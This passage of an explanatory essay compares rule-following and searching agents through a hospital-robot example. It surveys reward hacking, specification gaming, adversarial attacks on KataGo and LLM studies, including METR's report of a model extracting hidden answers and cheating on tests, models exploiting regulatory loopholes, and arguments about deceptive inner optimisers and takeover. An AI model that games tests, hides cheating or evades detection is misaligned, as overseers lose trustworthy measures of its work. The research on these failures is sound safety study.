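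Results like this depend heavily on the task and the particular policy. In *Look Ahead*, Zeer, Shbib and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly available ACT policy on a simulated task in which the robot has to push a T-shaped block onto a target of the same shape. An attempt succeeded if the block covered at least 95% of the target within 300 steps. The policy failed on all 50 attempts, and adding a search program raised its success rate only to 18%. They tested one trained copy on one kind of task, so another ACT policy might do far better. But pushing is difficult for a clone because an action that looks reasonable can knock the block away from the target, and the policy then has to continue from there.

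Some developers then train the cloned policy further by reinforcement learning. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on demonstrations, and in 2025 added reinforcement learning for a version called π\*0.6. The final rules of such a robot come partly from a reward, so its success rate doesn't measure how well it would have done by imitation alone.

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, is also a form of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the experts are the millions of people who wrote the text. The training algorithm minimises the same log loss. Tokens are separate choices, like left and right, so the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found for steering angles doesn't directly apply. But a language model continues from its own earlier words, so an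 early mistake can still lead it into a kind of text that people rarely write. In simplified experiments on generating text, Foster and colleagues found that performance mostly didn't depend on the length of the text, though the results were less clear than for the walking robot.

The model imitates what people write without seeing everything that led them to write it. A doctor writes "increase the dose" after examining a patient, but the model receives only the words that came before. It has to predict the sentence from whatever clues the notes contain, just as the cloned robot had to predict the porter's braking without hearing the nurse.

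## Does an agent that only follows rules look for loopholes?

A rule-following robot doesn't choose an action for the score it would bring, whether a programmer wrote its rules or it copied them from a porter. The hospital robot that searched for ways to earn credits scanned one tube over and over, while the robot with five rules went on delivering blood. According to a well-known argument, a robot that searches will find another trick if rescanning is forbidden.

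### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, describes an agent that ranks its options by some criterion. If the designers penalize the top-ranked option, similar options often still score well for the same reason. The agent may therefore choose the unpenalized option most similar to the penalized one.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with household chores. As its programmers make it more capable, it can consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it plans to give them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it plans research into a new drug. They forbid it to administer anything that affects the mind, and after a few more rounds it plans to pay people to do so. Eventually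 the penalties cover every such plan it can think of, so it goes back to the chores and the penalties seem to work. Then it becomes more capable again and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

According to the article, we should expect this pattern under three conditions:

- The agent is a consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions for their predicted consequences, or it runs some other search. When designers block one option, the search can then come upon a similar one that meets the same criterion.
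- The domain is so rich that the designers can't be sure they have described all the similar options. In noughts and crosses they could be sure, because they can check all nine squares and see that no other square works almost like the centre.
- The designers can't give the agent an exact test for what they value. In chess they can, because the rules define which final positions are wins.

An exact test helps only if the agent is good at applying it. The article describes a hypothetical early chess program with a flaw that makes it keep giving away its queen on the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may give away its queen on the left edge instead, because the flaw is still there.

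A critic in the article's comments agreed that it would be hopeless to build an AI that maximises something and then list exceptions, but doubted that sensible people would try. The critic also suggested that sophisticated AI systems may not pursue explicit goals at all. The person who replied thought the two of them might disagree about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich set of options. A rule-following agent in a hospital works in a rich domain and has no exact test for good care, so the argument applies to it unless it doesn't search over outcomes.

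### Three prohibitions for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital leaves its scanner unchanged, so every scan still counts, and adds prohibitions to the searching robot's program. Rescanning one tube earns 300 credits an hour.

The hospital first forbids the robot from scanning the same tube twice in a row. The search program drops every plan that does so and compares the rest. It finds that the robot can keep two tubes at the scanner and alternate between them. Each scan now takes 18 seconds, so the robot earns 200 credits an hour. The hospital then forbids scanning any barcode that the scanner has already logged. The program finds that the robot can use the label printer beside the scanner to give an old tube a new barcode. Printing each label and scanning it takes 30 seconds, so the robot earns 120 credits an hour.

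Finally the hospital forbids printing labels. If the program finds no other trick, the robot goes back to delivering tubes as intended for 6 credits an hour. It may do this for months, until the laboratory installs a second scanner with its own log. That log doesn't include barcodes scanned at the first scanner, so the robot can scan each tube twice, once at each scanner.

The hospital might hope that the robot will learn what its prohibitions have in common. A person who had heard all three would conclude that the hospital wants each sample counted once, and would leave the second scanner alone. Even a single prohibition takes some learning, since the robot has to recognise the same tube from different angles and in different light. But the prohibitions also fit other conclusions, such as "avoid tricks that the staff have noticed", which would favour tricks that are harder to see. Arbital's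 article argues more generally that human values are complicated and that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover every way an option can be bad.

Now suppose the hospital gives the same three prohibitions to the robot with five rules. Its behavior doesn't change, because its scanning rule applies only to new tubes and it has no rules for alternating tubes or printing labels. When the second scanner arrives, the robot drives past it. It still earns 6 credits an hour, as it did before the prohibitions.

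This comparison supports only the conclusion that nothing in an agent drives it towards gaps in its prohibitions if its rules are fixed and it applies no criterion to its options while it runs. The gaps remain, because the hospital is just as complicated and the prohibitions just as incomplete.

A prohibition can still redirect a rule-following agent. If a hospital closes its main corridor to robots, a robot controlled by a behaviour tree or a belief-desire-intention system may take the lift instead. But the robot takes whichever option its designer listed next, rather than choosing one by its score.

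Arbital's article recommends that AIs choose among strategies people have actively approved, instead of everything nobody has yet forbidden. A rule-following agent already works this way. For a searching agent, people would have to approve whole strategies, not just individual actions, because a robot that is allowed to pick up, drive and scan can rescan a tube using only approved actions.

The conclusion also requires the rules to stay fixed. If the hospital retrained its robot to earn credits after each prohibition, the retraining could add the next trick to the robot's rules. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced the exploits that language models learned through reinforcement learning, but didn't prevent them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that when loopholes were repeatedly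 patched during training, models often kept using the same exploit in a form that complied with the patches' wording.

### Stumbling into a loophole

An agent that never looks for loopholes can still exploit one by accident. Suppose technicians send used tubes back to the ward for disposal, and a nurse puts them on the rack where new samples wait. The robot treats every tube on that rack as new, so it takes the old tubes to the laboratory and scans them. The technicians send them back again, and the scanner logs a delivery each time the cycle repeats. The robot would still earn 6 credits an hour, so a manager who looked only at the totals would not notice the problem, but would probably notice a searching robot earning 300.

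Patches can fail here too. If the hospital forbids the robot from picking up tube 12, the robot picks up tube 13, because the prohibition doesn't change the faulty test for new tubes. So a series of failed patches doesn't prove that an agent searches.

The online post *malign generalization without internal search* argues that this kind of failure can be dangerous. Malign generalisation means that an agent stays competent in new circumstances but does something harmful that its designers didn't intend. The post's example is a simulated lunar lander, trained by reinforcement learning on landscapes where the landing pad is always red. A pair of flags marks the pad, but the agent may learn rules about red ground instead, such as running the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50% if the red ground is to the left, and both at 35% if it is directly below. When the real pad is blue and a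 nearby crater is red, the lander steers skilfully to the crater. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the lander has located the red ground correctly.

The post calls this a "switch case" agent, after a programming instruction that picks a response based on which case applies. It claims that such an agent could become highly capable, because each response could be a complicated program. Some of these programs could themselves search, for example for the fastest route to Paris.

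Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that this was just an optimizer whose objective depended on a switch. He also thought, though he was unsure, that an agent would need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. The post's author answered that anyone can invent an objective for an agent afterwards, a point Hubinger's paper had made with its bottle cap example. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search if collections of heuristics would have worked equally well.

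The lander example shows that an agent can fail in this way without searching. Ants may be a natural case: when they follow one another, they can end up walking in a circle, sometimes until they die. A commenter on the post noted that simple rules could reproduce this without any search inside an ant. But an agent that calls a route planner gets part of its ability from the planner's search, so the post doesn't establish that an agent with no search anywhere could do as much damage as one that searches. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later defined a similar failure, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. The definition applies whether or not the system searches internally.

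### Being steered into a loophole

Other people may look for loopholes in an agent's rules even if the agent doesn't. A person who learns a robot's rules can set up a situation that triggers the response they want. Anyone who knows that the hospital robot stops for obstacles can stop it by pushing a chair into the corridor. A technician whose bonus depended on deliveries could keep putting old tubes back on the rack so that the robot would deliver them again.

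Information Age reported that two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, each worked out how the automated trading system of the American firm Timber Hill reacted to certain patterns of trading, and used this to influence prices. Larsen said that "after acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves". Suppose, for example, that a program raises its price by 1 krone after every purchase, however small. A trader who owns 1,000 shares buys five more, one at a time, which pushes the price from 100 kroner to 105. He can then sell his 1,000 shares to the program for 5,000 kroner more than before.

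The trading pattern was so conspicuous that it set off automatic alarms at the Oslo stock exchange, according to a judgment published by the Norwegian courts (Norges domstoler). Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that both men received suspended prison sentences in 2010, but the Supreme Court eventually cleared them.

Better measurements come from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches through ways the game might continue, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

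In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing when ending the game would make the attacker the winner. The researchers then added a rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

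They then trained a new attacker against the version with the rule, and it found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. The attacker gets KataGo to build such a ring and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker loses to amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to learn. A Go expert on the team used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. By contrast, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 only with a two-stone advantage.

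More search made KataGo harder to beat with the ring attack, but the attack still won most games. It won all 1,000 games against the network playing without search. It won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and 72% at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Removing the search program made KataGo easier to beat with this attack, but these results don't show whether the network looks ahead internally.

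KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The improved program beat the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others, each time training new attackers:

| Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
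|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against an attack that doesn't use rings | 512 | 91% |
| More practice of this kind, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

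Search helped more when combined with some of these defences. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536. But no defence withstood every new attacker.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. People find these variations no harder to handle, but the defended programs lost to them. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that the search happens during the attacker's training. Neither KataGo nor a rule-following robot looks for ways around its own prohibitions, but outsiders can keep looking for them.

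### Is a predictable failure easier to repair?

A defender of rule-following agents can reply that these agents' failures are easier to find and repair. A faulty rule fails in the same way whenever its conditions hold, so engineers can reproduce the failure and correct the rule. A single hand-written rule, the ban on passing, stopped the first attacker completely. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding the attack. In his exchange with the post's author, Hubinger similarly thought that a fixed switch would be fairly easy to interpret. He worried more about agents whose objectives change as a result of their own optimisation.

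This reply works best when the rules are few and readable. Even XCON's sample orders left many of its rules untested. Faults in learned policies can go unnoticed for longer. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before they did. According to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers patched the passing trick by hand, but the ring attack was much harder to defend against. KataGo has no line of code about rings that a programmer could correct.

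A rigid failure can also be as harmful as an adaptive one. If a lunar vehicle drives into a red crater, the harm to the mission is the same whether or not the vehicle compared its options first. And if 200 hospitals each use an identical robot with a faulty rule, all 200 robots will drive into a bed in the same circumstances.

The advantage of rules appears after the first repair. Once somebody corrects the rule-following robot's test for new tubes, it won't look for another way to get credit for old ones. The searching robot still prefers any trick that earns more than 6 credits an hour, so the hospital has to keep finding and blocking new ones. In Arbital's story, the AI eventually becomes capable enough to stop its programmers from editing it. Rule-following agents are safer in this respect when people can survive the first failure and have time to correct it, but a later repair won't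 help a patient who has already been given the wrong blood.

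## What if the rules were themselves selected for their results?

An agent that doesn't compare outcomes while it runs can still exploit a loophole if its rules were selected for scoring well. Suppose the hospital hasn't repaired its scanner and lets a program improve the robot's five rules. The program makes 100 copies of the rules with small random changes, runs each copy in a simulator for an hour, keeps the copies that earn the most credits, and repeats the process with those.

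The original scanning rule is "if at the laboratory holding a new tube, scan it and set it down". In one copy, a random change deletes the word "new". The robot still sets each tube down after one scan, so its score stays the same and this copy may well survive. In a later round, another change deletes "and set it down". The rule is now "if at the laboratory holding a tube, scan it", so the robot keeps scanning the same tube. This robot earns about 300 credits an hour instead of 6, and its descendants soon replace all the other copies.

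No part of the finished robot predicts credits. It scans the tube because its rule fits the situation, and it would do the same if scans earned nothing. If the hospital repairs the scanner, this robot keeps scanning, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever. It won't look for a new trick, and it will get one only if the hospital runs the selection program again.

### Loopholes that selection has found

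Lenat's program EURISKO had heuristics that could create and change other heuristics. Each heuristic had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes how one of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. He couldn't see at first what was so good about it, but then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

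H59 was an ordinary if-then rule whose action happened to raise the score the program used to judge rules. Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where they couldn't modify it.

Evolutionary algorithms have produced many similar cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts from researchers. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they landed on a ship. Some of it applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, so the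 simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

In another case, students at the University of Texas entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. Most of the programs searched, but one was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output a move. It won many games by making a move extremely far away, because the other programs expanded their records of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

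Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection finds a loophole. But the stories do show that an agent needs very little machinery to exploit one, since a creature that gains speed by falling over doesn't have to predict anything.

Reinforcement learning produced a well-known example in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a trained agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

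DeepMind (2020) explains that the points were a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards the goal that is meant to help an agent learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, a designer gives every position on the course a number that rises towards the finish, and rewards the boat by the change in this number. Moving from 10 to 15 earns 5 and moving back loses 5, so a full circle earns nothing, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave points again on every lap.

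### Language models and loopholes in regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tested whether reinforcement learning would lead language models to loopholes in laws and contracts. Its test set, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two are based on real regulations as they stood before somebody closed a known loophole. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds. Training repeats four steps:

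1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, and writes several plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a fixed description and calculates a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans in its group.
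4. Training makes the better-rewarded plans more likely. Each successful exploit becomes a new patch.

In one setting, the model had to get a traveller to a destination cheaply. Its plan used "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a longer flight because it costs less and gets off at the connection. The traveller would take only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and keep frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. Nine of the ten real amendments had addressed loopholes that this one plan used.

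The main measure is recall, the share of known loopholes that a method found. The comparison methods produced the same number of plans but left the model's weights unchanged:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| One large batch of plans | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
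| Evolving a population of plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

On the real regulations, 91% of the strategies that reinforcement learning found matched a known loophole. But the untrained model found more than half of these loopholes from one batch of plans, and training added only about 7 points. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so they may have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

A transfer test gives better evidence that training stored something general. The best version trained only on real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained on those settings directly, and the same was true of the invented worlds. This version seems to have learned a way of approaching rules and applied it to rules it hadn't seen.

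Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found in the end. In three high-stakes settings, the most effective change to the training method reduced recall from 70% to 57%. All these figures depend on a language model judge to decide whether a plan matches a known loophole, though the judge agreed with humans on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The plans were never tried on a real airline or regulator.

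Selecting rules for their results doesn't always produce rules that exploit a loophole. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some language models learned to hack their reward under reinforcement learning while others did not. When hacking does develop, its timing may be predictable. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a simulation fitted to earlier training runs could forecast how changes such as a larger model or a different learning rate would shift the onset.

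### How much did GPT-5.6 Sol cheat?

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed information about secret tests.

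METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because no data remain for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any conclusions.

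Language models like this one reason in words before they act, so we can't tell from their cheating whether it comes from a selected rule or from search. GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned a habit of looking for hidden answers, or it may have predicted that cheating would score better than honest work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) leaves the same question open. It found that when five recent models could remember earlier games, those that had started hacking tended to do it again. Either a habit or a plan based on what worked last time would explain this.

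Training may also produce a general motive instead of a particular trick. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues, in an analysis it describes as speculative, that training can favour AIs that aim to do well in training and tests, because this goal is simple and works across many tasks. If this is right, such an AI would respond to a repair by looking for a new trick, as a searching robot does.

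### Would imitating people be safer?

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid the boat's behaviour, since most people would try to finish the race. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept humanity's extinction. Taking control and then letting humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced system should imitate people better than that.

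The claim covers only extinction, so it could hold even if a clone cheats at its job the way people do. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against the claim, most of which describe how some part of the imitator might take control of the whole.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that accurate prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices would have accuracy as its goal, and controlling the world's resources would help it achieve that goal, as it would almost any other. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only had visible effects inside the computation. The simplest account of those effects stops when the computation ends, so this part would have no reason to try to influence the outside world. The reply seems weaker for a system trained with a method like DAgger, where the system's outputs change what it has to predict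 next.

A good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, and in 2016 Paul Christiano described a strange one: intelligent beings in another world are producing the data and will later insert "mistakes" that serve their own interests. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight might reproduce the mistakes. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to pick our world by chance from all the worlds they might imitate, and that an explanation that picks out our world in the same way but leaves out the beings is simpler. The dispute is about which explanation is more complicated, and neither side has calculated this. Christiano thought his argument was only possibly correct.

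David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter object that such a system would need one rule for most situations and another for a few, which is more complicated than imitating people throughout. The recordings also contain no examples of people taking over the world to make sure they finish a task. But an imitator can still learn a wrong rule that happens to fit the recordings, as the robot that braked for its own red lamp did.

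In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a system trained on human text comes to treat its own output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author knows a plan that would work, so an imitation of a human author wouldn't produce one. They accept that someone could deliberately start the system on such a story. It could then carry out harmful acts that human authors do know how to describe in working detail.

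### The planner inside the imitator

Yudkowsky's 2023 argument bears most directly on rule-following agents. He argues that if a system can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, some part of the system must be able to work this out. That part might find that the best way to reach its goal is to gain control over people.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the planner may exist, but reply that human planning is "a bit lazy", so a system that imitates it doesn't need a planner that considers every means in the universe. They also point out that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose a clone simulates a porter who has found a bed in the corridor. Its planner works out that the porter would take the lift, and the clone uses this to predict the porter's next command. The planner has no goal of its own, and the system would carry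 out only the plan it expects the porter to follow.

This is a good answer to the claim about extinction, but it doesn't remove the planner. A table of responses would be far too large, so a system that imitates people well in varied situations probably has to do some planning, which is a reason to look for planning inside trained networks. If the porter looks for loopholes, a clone good enough to copy the porter's planning may find loopholes that appear in none of the recordings.

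The last argument adapts a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A network might contain a part with its own goal, which imitates people during training only so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues that goal once people start using the system. Cohen and Hutter have two main replies. First, nothing in imitation training would teach this part that the world continues after the next weight update. Second, its only job during training would be to approve the output of another part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually repurpose the weights involved for something more useful.

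They say that the second reply is "not a knockdown argument". It depends on how the network is built, and it becomes more complicated if the same weights are used for several tasks. Their case also doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so the argument doesn't show that the finished models are safe.

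### A clone copies cheating too

Suppose the porters who steer the robot get a bonus for each scan, and some of them rescan tubes at night when the laboratory is empty. The log loss is computed on these commands in the same way as on any others, so the clone can lower its loss by learning "if nobody is in the laboratory, scan the tube again". It would then make the extra scans only when nobody was there to see them, although no part of the robot aims to hide anything.

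Developers often train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, a form of imitation called distillation. In *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote solutions for this purpose, and about 1.2% of them contained a reward hack even after filtering. A share this small can be hard to notice when reading a sample of the data.

Removing the visible examples may not be enough. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents on filtered data from teachers with unsafe habits. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in a test with structured commands. In a test where commands took effect over several steps, it was 20 points higher than in a comparison group. Results varied widely between training runs. The students became more destructive mainly when their instructions were ambiguous, and still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions.

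### Does training for results wear rules down?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether such prohibitions would survive if developers kept training an agent for results. Those who expect them to erode argue that an agent sometimes earns less reward by obeying a prohibition, so training reinforces any variation that gets round it. Suppose the hospital robot has learned not to rescan tubes and obeys this rule on 99% of its visits to the laboratory, but rescans on the other 1% and earns far more. If each round of training raises the odds of rescanning by half, the robot will rescan on more than half of its visits after 12 rounds.

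The calculation assumes that the robot sometimes breaks the rule and earns more reward when it does. If the robot never rescans during training, training can't reward rescanning. If the hospital catches each violation and deducts more reward than the robot gained, training strengthens the rule. But if the hospital catches only some kinds of violation, training can strengthen the rule for those and weaken it for the rest.

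Those who think that rules can last point out that most people follow broad rules even when they are capable of more detailed reasoning, and that current language models follow rules fairly well. They also distinguish a rule that an agent obeys grudgingly from a value such as honesty. An honest person doesn't look for technically true ways to deceive people, and uses intelligence to stay honest in unfamiliar situations. If training gave an agent such a value, the agent would have a reason to preserve it and build it into any successor. Tests of the agent's behaviour would often reveal whether training had failed to instil the value, unless the agent was deliberately hiding the failure.

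Sceptics reply that nobody knows how to instil such a value firmly enough to survive as an agent becomes more capable and has more options. Some constraints also apply only to what an agent does itself. An agent that would never rescan a tube might build a second robot that does, just as a person who hates picking up insects may be happy for someone else to do it.

The available experiments don't settle this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that telling models to obey the law reduced hacking without ending it, but this tested instructions rather than trained values. SocioHack shows that larger penalties for bad outcomes may only delay an exploit, but its models had no trained commitment to the purpose of the regulations. A better test would give a model a firm constraint, train it for results over a long period in which violations sometimes improve those results, and measure how often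 it breaks the constraint during training.

### Patching is also selection

Designers who repair an agent by hand are also selecting for results, though slowly, because they change the versions that visibly fail and keep those that seem to work. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. When he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, he got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

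Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent. After a while the organisms' speed began to rise anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. In response, organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that speed up copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

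These organisms got past the test without searching for a gap in it, because the test deleted the ones it caught and the rest multiplied. If a hospital's technicians read its robots' logs each week and corrected any rule that led to obvious rescanning, then after some years the only tricks left could be those that don't show in the logs. Unlike a scoring program, the technicians know what the scans are for and can reject a high-scoring version that defeats that purpose, but only if they notice the fault.

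METR has a similar concern about language models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models show much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR says a test before release can't distinguish a model that hides its cheating from one that has stopped, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

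## How much capability does an agent lose without search?

In principle, an agent without search need not lose any capability, since a complete table of responses could copy everything a searching agent does. But the hospital robot got stuck behind the bed because nobody had written a rule for using the lift. How much capability an agent loses therefore depends on how many situations it can meet and whether a reasonably small set of rules can cover them.

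### The debate over universal plans

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed having a planning program work out a robot's reactions to all anticipated situations before the robot starts. He called the result a universal plan. His example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them down. A robot with an ordinary plan has to replan whenever the baby moves a block, but one with a universal plan looks at the blocks and finds its next action in the plan.

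Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would be far too large. Suppose the hospital robot's situation consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the corridor is clear and whether the lift is working. If the facts can occur in any combination, there are 2^40 situations, or about 1.1 trillion.

Ginsberg showed by counting that a plan usually can't be compressed. The simplest kind of plan has two possible answers, act or wait, for each of the 1.1 trillion situations, so there are 2^(1.1 trillion) such plans. A description k bits long can distinguish at most 2^k plans, so most of them need about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes, which is no shorter than the full table. A modern disk could hold that much, but each additional fact doubles the table's size, and with 60 facts it would be a million times larger. Ginsberg did the calculation for circuits built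 from logic gates and found the same growth.

He did not object to preparing for likely events, but he concluded that when something unlikely happens, an agent must either plan again or accept the limits its designer built in. He thought fixed responses were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, where speed matters most. But a person whose blocks keep being taken by a baby might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, perhaps depending on whose baby it is.

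### A small circuit that copies stacks of blocks

David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and real tasks aren't arbitrary. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In real tasks, the right action is often the same in a huge number of situations. The hospital robot's rule "if something stands in the way, stop" depends on only one of the 40 facts, so this rule alone covers half of the 1.1 trillion situations.

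Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations. Chapman took a day to write a program, Blockhead, that copies any stack of lettered blocks. It keeps track of a few places in the scene with markers, and works roughly as follows:

1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find another block with the same letter.
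3. Move anything on top of that block to the table.
4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block, and repeat until there are no more blocks to copy.

The circuit that chooses the agent's actions has only 152 gates. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements. The number of arrangements makes no difference because the circuit ignores whatever is irrelevant to the current step. For example, it removes any blocks on top of the one it needs without checking which blocks they are.

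But the circuit relies heavily on a visual system that can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene, and Chapman's version read the simulator's data instead of analysing an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution used special sensors, one of which measured how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman's visual operations are more general, and he argued that people have nearly all of them too. He also accepted that many tasks need plans, and that Pengi, a game-playing program with a similar design, couldn't cope with some kinds of new situation.

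Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a way of using more memory to save time. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* later calculated how much memory these plans need for stacking blocks. With N blocks there are about N^N situations, but plan size grew only in proportion to N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 makes the plan about eight times larger, while the number of situations grows by a factor of about 10^16. The plans stay small because their rules, like production rules, contain variables, so one rule can apply to any block.

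*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* distinguishes plans that give an action for every situation from stores of earlier planning results that cover only some situations. Soar's chunking, which saves the results of searches as rules, is an example of the second.

### Why no small, fast plan can solve everything

Structure makes some universal plans small, but it can't do so for every task. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation is false, some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. It is complete if it reaches the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable.

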